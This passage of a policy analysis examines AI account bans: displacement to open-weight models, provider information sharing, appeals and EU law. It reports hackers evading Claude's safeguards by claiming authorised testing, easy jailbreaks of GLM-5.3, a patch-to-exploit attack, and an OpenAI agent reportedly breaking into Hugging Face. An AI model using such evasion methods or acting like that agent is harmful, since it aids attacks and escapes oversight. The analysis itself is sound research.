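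Several milder measures on social media also depend on other people. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) concerns a feature that shows readers where an account is based. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), the messaging campaign also affected people it had never targeted. The researchers think this happened because participants engaged less with hateful users, and the platform then made those users less visible. Neither method would work in a private conversation with a model, which has no other readers and no ranking.

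### Groups, single accounts and missing evidence

Reddit's largest bans also differed from a provider's because they closed communities but left users' accounts open. Of the users studied in *The Great Ban*, 84 per cent continued to use Reddit. People whose accounts are closed by an AI provider don't have that option, so the 15.6 per cent who left Reddit cannot be used to predict how many banned AI users will give up.

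Reddit's case more closely resembles a provider that removes one capability and leaves the account open, as OpenAI does when Astra refuses most dual-use security work for accounts it rates as higher risk. It gives some reason for optimism about this approach. Most people stayed on Reddit, where the company could still see them, and on average they behaved slightly better. But a minority got worse, so a provider would need to keep monitoring the accounts it restricts.

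Banning a whole group also affects members who have done nothing wrong, and Reddit acted regardless of what each member had written. Model providers mostly judge accounts one at a time, which should be fairer, but they sometimes act against groups too, as when Anthropic suspended the accounts of about 70 employees at once.

Outsiders can check a social media company's enforcement in ways they can't check an AI provider's, because requests to AI agents are private. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested whether Twitter users who posted hate were more likely to be suspended, after allowing for factors such as the age of the account and the number of tweets. They were no more likely to be suspended in a sample of 214,624 users grouped by language, but about five percentage points more likely in another sample grouped by country. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026)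 provides a dataset of what users did before and after moderation, so that other researchers can repeat earlier studies.

Providers could fill part of this gap by running experiments. Suppose a provider finds 10,000 accounts with minor violations for which either a warning or a week without one feature would be reasonable. It could randomly assign each account one or the other, then compare how many accounts in each group break the rules again within 90 days. Yildirim and colleagues urged Twitter to run such tests, register the design in advance and share the results. A provider would also have to report how many accounts became inactive, since a user who stops sending suspicious requests may have given up or may be sending them to another company.

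## Moving to other providers and to open-weight models

A banned user who never returns to the provider may still continue the same activity elsewhere, by opening an account with a competitor or running an open-weight model on their own machine. How much a ban reduces risk therefore depends on how many offenders move and how capable the replacement model is.

### The net effect of a ban

Suppose a provider bans a group of offenders. A share s of them give up, a share d move to another model, and the rest return to the same provider under new accounts. Let q be the usefulness of the new model for the offender's purpose, compared with the one they lost. The share of the group's risk that the ban removes is

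risk removed = s + d(1 − q)

Offenders who stop pose no further risk. Those who move pose a fraction q of their former risk, and those who return pose all of it once they are back. If 30 per cent stop (s = 0.3), 50 per cent move (d = 0.5) and the rest return, then at q = 0.8 the ban removes 40 per cent of the risk. If the replacement is worse and q falls to 0.5, the ban removes 55 per cent.

A benchmark score is a poor guide to q, because an offender also cares about which requests a model refuses. A ransomware gang may get more from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that blocks most of its requests, in which case q is above 1. At q = 1.2, the ban in the example removes only 20 per cent of the risk, and above q = 1.6 it increases the risk.

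The formula also leaves out what the provider can learn while the account is open. The provider can read the requests, link the account to others, warn victims and inform the police. Once the offender runs a model privately, no provider can see or report the activity. If watching the account would lead to an arrest in a share w of cases, and a ban gives up that chance, the ban is better only when s + d(1 − q) is greater than w. For petty fraudsters, w is probably close to zero, so the provider should ban them. For the few most dangerous users, the provider may do better to contact the police before banning them and keep blocking harmful answers in the meantime.

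### Several models in one operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports on the wider operation mention locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models. The Takaichi campaign may have used these models or relied on human writers.

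The refusal stopped very little, but because the account stayed open, OpenAI learned that the campaign had started and which hashtags it used. Its investigators then found matching posts on several sites. Hardly anyone had seen them, and no video they found on one YouTube channel had more than four views. By the user's count, social networks had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which probably limited it more than ChatGPT's refusal did. If OpenAI had banned the user at the first request, it might never have seen the status report.

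This user went on without ChatGPT after a refusal, while the account was still open. Evidence of people who moved because of a ban is much scarcer. The nearest case is in OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. OpenAI had disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024. Anthropic disrupted another operation in 2025, and OpenAI used Anthropic's published account to link the two to the same actor. OpenAI presents this as a striking example of how offenders "can hop between models". But the actor may have been using Claude all along, so the link alone doesn't show that the ban caused the move.

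Other offenders in that report used several models at the same time. A Russian-origin operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware, and also asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm that they carried out this automation.

These cases suggest that moving is easy, since an offender who already has a second model set up can switch within minutes of a ban, but they don't give a value for d. To estimate d, two providers would have to compare dates and count the offenders who first appeared at one company, or became much more active there, shortly after the other banned them.

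### Criminal use of open-weight models in 2026

Attackers now run whole operations on open-weight models. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described an attacker who used DeepSeek as an autonomous agent and gave it orders through Telegram. The agent looked for targets and their weaknesses, found tools to exploit them and started attacks without further human help. However, the break-ins that Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual work. The attacker had also set up four other Chinese models and made only limited use of Western tools. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes what appears to be the same person, a Chinese speaker who targeted Asian organisations.

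State-affiliated groups in China have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware, according to researchers cited in Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, and these cases don't show that bans pushed anyone towards DeepSeek. Attackers in China have good reason to choose it anyway, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there.

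Some attackers still prefer the commercial models. *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED article, reports that the security company CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups that had left their AI systems exposed on the open internet. Between May and August, the groups attacked targets including health care organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia. They used mostly Claude, with some DeepSeek, and often got past the safeguards by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. They could have avoided that trouble by using only DeepSeek, so their use of Claude suggests that q was still below 1 for them.

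Google's threat researchers found something similar in a toolkit called Xantharox. Its sellers advertised it on the dark web as a custom-made AI for attackers, but it ran on open-source tools and public models such as Gemini, as ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* explains. Criminals were stealing API keys to get access to these models. A provider can still disrupt such a product by cancelling the stolen keys, at least until its makers steal more or switch to another model.

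They may find that easier with newer open-weight models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. Even so, safeguards in an open-weight model can only slow an attacker who has its files, because the attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

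### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, by finding the first closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability for models available on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI has its own index, and its researcher Barry used a version for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI also tested how well models follow furniture assembly from photos, and lists the result in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies, the American standards centre CAISI and Britain's AISI, ran tests in the summer. AISI reported its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

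| Field | Open-weight model | Distance behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 (China) | 6 months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
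| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Best available in September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Open-weight models are probably four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed over the following year. It is unclear whether it is still narrowing. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Barry's longer estimate came after those jumps. However, Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 to one of the two models, Claude Mythos Preview, which would put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind. All of these estimates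 predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends partly on the test. Developers can tune a model to do well on published questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Longer tasks may also reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short exercises but almost seven on a simulated attack against a company network, although AISI has fewer of these longer tests and considers them weaker evidence. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from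 an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

When closed models gain a dangerous new ability, banning an offender protects other people until an open-weight model gains it too. If open-weight models take six months to catch up, a ban one month after the ability first appears keeps it from the offender for up to five months, provided they can't get it from another closed model. A ban after eight months doesn't keep it from an offender who can run the open-weight model. Bans therefore achieve most against the newest abilities, and only temporarily. Models have long been able to write scam messages and simple malware, so an offender who moves to an open-weight model for these loses almost no quality.

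Limiting access to Mythos is still useful if defenders use the delay to repair software. In that case, Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that advances in open-weight models have made the debate about limiting access irrelevant. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations to which Anthropic gave early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Each one they repair before an attacker's model can find it stays fixed even after open-weight models catch up.

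In a contest of this kind, the gap can matter for longer than six months. A defender with the best model can search for flaws that an attacker's older model would miss, and stays ahead when both get better models. The advantage shrinks if attackers don't have to find the flaws themselves. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases and took about $1,000 of computing. Delivering the fixes faster would have prevented this, but restricting the best models would not.

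A model's price matters as well as its ability. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that lacks the skill for one step will keep failing there. Repeated attempts also give the victim more chances to notice the attack.

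### Hardware, hosts and licences

A strong open-weight model is free to download, but running it costs money. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they need 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a high-end gaming graphics card has. Compressing them to half a byte each would still require 160 gigabytes and might make the answers worse. An offender could instead rent a server with eight data-centre chips. If each chip cost $2.50 an hour, the server would cost $480 a day. That would deter a teenager with a grudge, but a gang that earns thousands of dollars from one victim could easily afford it.

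Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company's paid API, with an account that the company can close. The prices AISI compared were for such services, run by the models' own developers. AISI points out that monitoring and user bans "cannot be universally applied once weights are made public", but a host can still apply them to its own customers. A banned customer can get the same model from another host, though, so q is 1 and the ban's only effect is the inconvenience of switching. Companies that rent out bare servers can also close accounts, although they usually can't see what a model running on those servers is writing.

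Some developers try to control misuse through a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 106 of them, or 21.2 per cent, had an acceptable-use policy. More than 61 per cent had permissive licences, which let people use the model for almost anything. Z.ai used one such licence, the MIT licence, for GLM-5.3, after vetted security partners had tested the model for two weeks.

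Even a strict policy may have no legal force. Chae and colleagues note that a user may never have agreed to it, especially if it is only a linked web page, and American courts are reluctant to enforce such terms. A permissive licence can also contradict the policy. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under a licence that leaves little room for restrictions. It is also doubtful whether copyright, on which these licences depend, covers a model's weights.

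The developer also has no account to close, cannot take back a downloaded copy, and often has no way to find out about licence violations. A licence can influence a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect, but it will not influence someone who is already planning to break into a hospital's computers.

### Lawful users who move

Honest users can switch too, so a wrongful ban does them less harm when there is a good alternative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers previously paid Anthropic for. Open-weight models are also good enough for some urgent security work. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the attack, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*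 (2026) and Shen's *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Nobody had banned Hugging Face, but the case suggests that a wrongly banned security team could still turn to an open-weight model.

A business that moves still has to rewrite its instructions, test its agents again and explain the change to clients. A client or a government contract may also forbid Chinese models. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. If the US government limits Chinese models, as some politicians want, law-abiding American firms will lose the better replacement, while criminals who already have the files will ignore the limits.

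A wrongful ban can also make a careful, honest user's agent more dangerous to others. If the user switches the agent to an open-weight model on their own server, no provider can monitor or pause it. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in another set of Irregular's tests.

### What providers tell one another

Providers can make it harder for banned users to move to another provider by sharing information about them. After OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking group that was developing malware, it "shared relevant indicators with industry partners". It did the same after banning a group of Korean-language accounts. In computer security, indicators are usually technical traces such as web addresses, email addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files.

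Providers also get information from outside sources. Two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had published research on a group that sent phishing emails to targets including Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI found accounts whose activity matched, and at least one was registered with an email address that the group had reportedly used for phishing. The shared address is strong evidence because it connects the account to an attack outside ChatGPT. The A2Z case shows that a public report can be enough for one provider to recognise an actor that another has found.

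Providers also have a formal channel for sharing information, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These subjects concern methods of attack more than individual customers, so sharing them is a safer place to start. If one provider finds a jailbreak, the others can block it without learning anybody's name, and nobody loses an account if the providers are wrong about it.

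Sharing the names of banned users would do more to stop people from moving, but open-weight models limit the benefit. In the first example, half the offenders moved to a replacement with an average q of 0.8. Suppose 30 per cent of all offenders went to another provider, where q was 0.9, and 20 per cent to an open-weight model, where it was 0.65. If providers shared their bans perfectly and everyone who had gone to another provider used the open-weight model instead, the risk removed would rise from 40 to 47.5 per cent. If a third of them gave up and the rest switched, it would rise to 54 per cent. The gain from sharing shrinks as open-weight models improve.

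When providers copy each other's bans, they also spread the mistakes. If a provider bans 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake, and four competitors copy the list, those 50 lose access to five companies, which adds 200 wrongful exclusions. If each competitor instead checked its own evidence and wrongly excluded one in ten of the 50, there would be 20 additional wrongful exclusions. Copied bans also look like independent confirmation. An employee reviewing an appeal may well reject it after seeing that four other companies have banned the same person, although all four relied on the first company's mistake.

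Providers that share information about people should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, and ban someone only on evidence of their own. Each entry should give the reason for the ban, so that other providers can tell a subscriber who ran OpenClaw on the wrong plan from a ransomware gang. Entries should also expire, and a provider that overturns a ban has to tell every company that received the name. This would be a lot of work, since Anthropic would have had to send out 42,000 corrections if it had shared all its bans from the first half of 2026.

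Sharing names is easiest to justify for a small number of serious offenders whom investigators have carefully identified, such as the people behind a scam network or a state hacking group. The checks are practical for so few people, and these offenders could do great harm at the next provider. A shared list of the millions of accounts that automated systems close would mostly contain throwaway email addresses that nobody will use again, along with the names of some people who did nothing wrong.

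## Notice, reasons and appeal in practice

Users whom a provider bans by mistake can usually regain access only by appealing to that same provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept appeals, but they differ in how much they tell users and how many chances users get to respond. The table compares the rules on Anthropic's help page about appeals, OpenAI's page about warnings, suspensions and closures, and Google's *Your account is disabled*, which covers entire Google accounts.

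| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the ban | No promise to give one | In the notice | Shown at sign-in |
| Where to appeal | Form, after logging in to the banned account | Link in the email, or an online form | "Start Appeal" button, after signing in |
| Who decides | Safeguards team | Not specified | A Google reviewer, at least for second appeals |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None | None |
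| Second appeal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, for some violations |
| Copy of the user's data | Export, restricted for some violations | No export mentioned | Download from some services, with exceptions |

### What the message tells the user

OpenAI's users may first learn of a ban when they try to log in and see a message that their account "has been deleted or deactivated". People who deleted their own accounts see the same message. OpenAI's help page *Oops! You do not have an account* advises readers to look for an email, including in their spam folder.

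The email may not explain much more. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a user reports that OpenAI wrote only that it had detected activity that violated its policies and had ended access immediately. Another user, in *What is the logic behind the account suspension?*, was given a category, "cyber abuse". A category at least identifies the rule, but someone with several years of conversations still has to guess which conversation led to the suspension.

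OpenAI's pages differ on whether it owes users a reason. The help page says the notice contains the reason. But *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, says only that OpenAI "may notify you with details and reasons", which would let it withhold the reason without breaking its policy.

On its help page, Anthropic lists three general grounds for bans (repeated violations of the usage policy, an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service) but doesn't promise to tell users which one applies. A user who isn't told might appeal on the wrong ground, for example by sending proof of address after a ban for malware.

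### One chance to explain

Users may not learn that they have only one appeal until they have lost it. In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a ChatGPT user of about four years describes searching for a film connected with a widely reported criminal case. ChatGPT refused to answer, and the next day OpenAI closed the account for "Child Sexualization Activity". The user sent a fairly brief appeal. OpenAI rejected it within minutes and said it would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case." Support staff then repeatedly advised the user to appeal again through the link in the first email.

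This is only the user's side, and OpenAI may have had other evidence. But its advice contradicted its decision, and the user would have written a fuller appeal if they had known it was their last. Google handles this better. Where it limits users to two appeals, it tells them before they submit the first. They can add information to the second, which a Google reviewer evaluates. OpenAI could at least give the same advance warning, which would take almost no effort.

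OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also forbid "manifestly unfounded submissions" to its appeals process. This is a sensible defence against people who file thousands of appeals for throwaway accounts, but a user who doesn't know what they are accused of can hardly judge whether their appeal is unfounded.

### Who decides, and how fast

Many users conclude from a quick rejection that no human read their appeal. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, seeyoshirun, who writes adult fiction, reports that an appeal was rejected after 16 minutes. The account had been banned under the rules on child sexual abuse material, although the user says every character in the sexual scenes was at least 22. They argued that nobody could have read their long history in that time, but a reviewer might need to read only the flagged conversation, which could take less than 16 minutes.

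Haruhi968 (2026), in *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, reports that a first appeal was rejected on 30 June, five days after the ban, and that the case was then closed to further requests. The user appealed again on 5 July and was rejected within seconds. Software almost certainly sent the second rejection, but that doesn't show whether a person or software decided the first, because a system closed to further appeals would reject any new one immediately.

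OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but it doesn't say whether a person takes part in every review. It could end much of the speculation about this by stating in each decision whether someone had read the appeal and the flagged conversation.

For some users, OpenAI's public forum has become an unofficial second appeal. Forum staff took up the cases of seeyoshirun and Haruhi968 after their appeals were rejected. They also added a follow-up to the case of cucumberEl, a subscriber of more than three years who believed that only software had answered their appeals (*Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*). The outcomes aren't public. This route favours people who write persuasive posts and happen to catch staff's attention. It is also awkward to use, since Haruhi968 could not log in to the forum with the banned account and had to post from another one.

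None of the companies commits to a deadline. Anthropic warns that its replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and more email. An older OpenAI help page promised a response "as promptly as possible". A Google guide from early 2025 gave the most useful estimate, which was two business days for most reviews.

In February 2026, Google suspended users of Antigravity, its coding tool, over OpenClaw, then reinstated them all on 27 February. Varun Mohan had at first suggested that only eligible users would get their access back, according to PiunikaWeb. The reinstatement announcement, which the blogger DeepakNess copied, promised "clear steps for users to restore their account" in future.

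Those steps seem to have worked badly. A user in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* complained that the appeal form had a checkbox and no space for an explanation. Such a form suits people who unknowingly broke the rule and now accept it, but it gives people who never broke it no way to say so. The user who started *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* submitted the form several times and heard nothing for four days. Google's staff then announced another automatic reinstatement. The user got the account back but reported a second ban on 1 April, this time for "abusive activity".

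Automatic reinstatement is quick and fair to users affected by a known fault. But nobody reviews the individual accounts, so whatever triggered the monitor may still be there and can trigger it again.

### Data, money and unfinished work

Anthropic handles banned users' data better than Google or OpenAI because it offers an export on the same screen as the appeal form. Google may refuse a download after certain violations, such as hijacking someone's account or sharing terrorist content, or when a valid legal request requires it. OpenAI's page on account closures doesn't describe a way to download data.

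Users report losing business workflows and prepaid credit as well as old chats. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a user reports that the ChatGPT workflows they had built for their own business and for clients all stopped overnight. In *My account has been deactivated*, a user reports losing access to about $400 of prepaid credit. During a temporary suspension, OpenAI requires users to send refund questions to its support address and to appeal separately through the link in the suspension email.

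None of the three help pages explains what happens to an agent that is in the middle of a task. If an agent is moving a firm's customer records to a new system when the ban arrives, it may leave some in the old system and some in the new one. A firm that runs the harness on its own computer will still have a log of the completed steps. If the log is in the provider's app, the firm may need an export to find out where the agent stopped.

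### What a short notice protects

Providers have good reason to keep notices brief and send them late, since precise explanations help offenders avoid detection and advance notice gives them time to finish an attack.

The value of withholding the reason for a ban depends on how easily an offender can replace an account. Suppose a provider monitors 16 features of each account, such as its payment card, its location and the wording of its requests, and one of them triggered a ban. If the provider names the feature, the offender can change it in the next account. Otherwise, they can change half of the features in a new account and see whether another ban follows. Each test halves the number of possible triggers, so four tests are enough to identify it. Withholding the reason therefore delays the offender by about four hours if a new account takes an hour to get, and by up to 40 days if it takes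 ten days.

An honest user can't run these tests without breaking the rule against returning after a ban. So where new accounts are easy to get, vague notices do little to stop offenders but leave innocent people unable to defend themselves.

A provider can give useful reasons without revealing how it detects violations. It could name the rule ("help with hacking") and the conduct ("a conversation on 24 June about breaking into a server") but withhold the signal, such as a classifier's score or a payment card that links the account to another one. Naming the rule reveals almost nothing, since the provider has already published it. Naming the conduct reveals a little more, because an offender learns which conversation the monitor flagged, but for most users it is worth that risk. The recruiter who lost an account after pasting in CVs from security specialists could have cleared up such an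 accusation in two sentences. Where a provider has evidence of an organised group, it could disclose the conduct only to the person who reviews the appeal.

Secrecy is even harder to justify for rules about location, payment or subscription plans. Telling customers that they appear to be in an unsupported country lets honest ones send a visa or a local bill to show where they are, and it doesn't help anyone write malware.

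### Suspending first and reviewing quickly

Whether a provider should suspend an account before or after reviewing it depends on how accurate the monitor is and how much damage an offender can do during the review.

In the earlier example of a monitor for a rare offence, about 15 of every 100 flagged accounts belonged to violators. Suppose a review takes two days. If the provider suspends all 100 accounts first, the 85 honest users lose a total of 170 days of access. If it reviews them first, the 15 violators keep access for a total of 30 more days. Suspending first is better only if a violator does at least about six times as much harm in a day as an honest user suffers from a day without the account. That is easily true of someone attacking a hospital, but not of a subscriber who runs an unapproved harness. A faster review reduces the harm whichever comes first. If it took two hours, suspending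 first would make the honest users lose a total of only about seven days.

Suspended users could also keep read-only access, so they could open old conversations, bills and usage records but not send anything to a model. With this access, the administrators at the suspended agricultural company could have seen what their API key, which still worked, was costing them. Read-only access adds hardly any risk, because users cannot run an agent by reading old text. A provider may reasonably hide conversations that contain dangerous instructions, as Anthropic can with its exports.

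A provider can also match the penalty to the offence. OpenAI says it considers how severe a violation is and whether the user has committed others before, and Google can block a user from one service without closing the whole account. In the film search case, ChatGPT had already refused the request. If OpenAI had no other evidence, a short suspension while someone read the user's explanation would have protected children just as well as an immediate permanent ban.

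### Is another safeguard worth its cost?

The test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) can help decide how much procedure a banned user should get. It weighs a person's possible loss and the value of a further safeguard against the burden of providing it. Before the government stopped George Eldridge's disability payments, it told him its reasons and let him reply in writing. He could also get a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. This is more than many banned users get, and it makes the case weaker support for acting first and listening later than it is sometimes taken to be.

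As a rough formula, the test makes a further review of an appeal worthwhile if

p × L > c + r × H

Here p is the chance that the review corrects a wrongful ban, L is the loss this saves the user, c is the cost of the review, r is the chance that the review restores a real violator by mistake, and H is the harm that violator then does. The table's inputs, including the losses and harms, are all invented. In it, p is 5 per cent, r is 1 per cent, and c is $12.50, for a 15-minute review at $50 an hour.

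| User and accusation | Loss avoided (L) | Harm if wrong (H) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user, spam | $50 | $1,000 | $2.50 | $22.50 | No |
| Freelancer, spam | $5,000 | $1,000 | $250 | $22.50 | Yes |
| Freelancer, hacking | $5,000 | $1 million | $250 | $10,012.50 | No |
| Freelancer, hacking, account restored without security features | $4,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $22.50 | Yes |

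The last two rows show why a provider deciding an appeal should have options between restoring full access and upholding the ban. If it restores the account but withholds help with hacking, the freelancer can return to most of their work, and a wrong decision does far less damage. The first row is harder to accept because it suggests that casual users don't merit a careful review. They should still get a reason, since adding the name of a rule to an automatic email takes almost no effort. Some losses, such as years of private conversations, are also hard to measure in money.

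### How often a second reviewer disagrees

The hardest value to estimate is p, because AI providers don't publish the results of second reviews of rejected appeals. Social media offers some evidence. Platforms in the EU reversed about 30 per cent of the decisions that users appealed to them directly. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that independent out-of-court dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and disagreed with the platform in 52 per cent of those they resolved.

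Results from one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, show how much such a percentage depends on which decisions are counted. From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. It decided over 7,000 more cases in the user's favour by default because the platform had not sent the content. Including these would raise the rate to 88 per cent. In its first report, on the period to August 2025, the centre included defaults when it described more than three-quarters of its decisions as overturning the platform (Appeals Centre Europe).

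For suspended accounts, the closest comparison with AI bans, the centre found the platform wrong in only 35 per cent of the cases where it received the content. However, it received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases, so the error rate across all of them could be anywhere from about 1 per cent, if the platforms were right in all the others, to 98 per cent, if they were wrong. Platforms might also be quicker to send the content when it supports their decision, which would make 35 per cent too low. On the other hand, users who take a case to an outside body are probably more likely than average to be innocent, which would make it too high as an estimate for all suspensions.

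These decisions don't bind the platforms, so winning a case may not restore the account. Outside review can work when a platform cooperates. A Romanian user complained in March 2025 that TikTok had suspended their account for hate speech. The centre received the post in May and found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the decision. But the centre takes 65 days on average, which is too long for a freelancer whose work has stopped.

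A large company can decide appeals much faster. According to *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, Google announced in November 2025 that it resolved 99 per cent of appeals against suspended advertising accounts within 24 hours. Google has a strong reason to decide these appeals quickly because advertisers bring in its revenue, and some of the decisions could still be wrong.

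AI providers could directly measure how often they wrongly turn down appeals. About 356,000 of the appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 did not restore the user's account. Anthropic could give a random sample of 1,000 of these to new reviewers who didn't know the first decision. At 15 minutes each, that would take 250 hours. If the new reviewers disagreed with the first decision in 5 per cent of cases, roughly 18,000 users might have lost their appeals wrongly. Publishing the disagreement rate every six months would also show whether the first reviewers were improving.

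### How many reviewers it takes

A large provider can afford to have a person review every appeal. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals over six months come to about 2,200 a day. At 15 minutes each, they would take 550 hours a day, or about 70 reviewers working eight hours every day. With weekends off, that means nearly 100 employees, and somewhat more to cover holidays. At $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $5 million over the six months, roughly what 4,100 subscribers to a $200-a-month plan pay in that time.

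Reviewing every ban before it takes effect would require almost 2,000 reviewers every day, given 11.4 million bans in six months. Many of those reviewers would spend their time on fake accounts whose operators never complain. Waiting for an appeal takes less staff time to find the cases that need attention, as long as users know that they can appeal and what accusation they have to answer.

Fifteen minutes may be too short for a complicated case, such as a security tester's work over several months. A provider could give a second, longer review to users who have had an account for years or paid for a long time. They usually have more to lose, and someone who has behaved well for three years is less likely to be running a throwaway account. If 5 per cent of Anthropic's appeals came from such users, there would be about 110 a day. Spending half an hour on each would occupy seven reviewers.

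This may favour people with money. Counting the age of a free account as well as payments would make it fairer. But criminals could buy or steal old accounts, so age should get a user a more careful review, not a presumption of innocence. The review can also help the real owner of a stolen account. If someone requests ransomware from an account that has had no problems for three years, a reviewer can compare the dates and locations of its logins. OpenAI already asks people who appeal when they suspect someone else had access.

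## What the law requires when an account is closed

Several European Union laws require reasons, human review or access to data, but it is often unclear whether these laws apply to an AI model. In the United States, a banned user relies mostly on a contract the provider wrote.

### The Digital Services Act

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, mainly with social networks, marketplaces and web hosts in mind. A few of its duties apply to all intermediary services, while others apply only to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. The duties that would most help a banned user apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public.

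The last two columns of the table are interpretations, not settled law.

| Duty | Services it binds | Private chats with a model | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the terms proportionately (Article 14) | All intermediary services | Probably | Doubtful |
| Give reasons for a restriction (Article 17) | Hosting services | Arguably | Doubtful |
| Handle complaints with qualified staff (Article 20) | Online platforms | Probably not | No |
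| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms | Probably not | No |
| Warn before suspending for frequent illegal content (Article 23) | Online platforms | Probably not | No |

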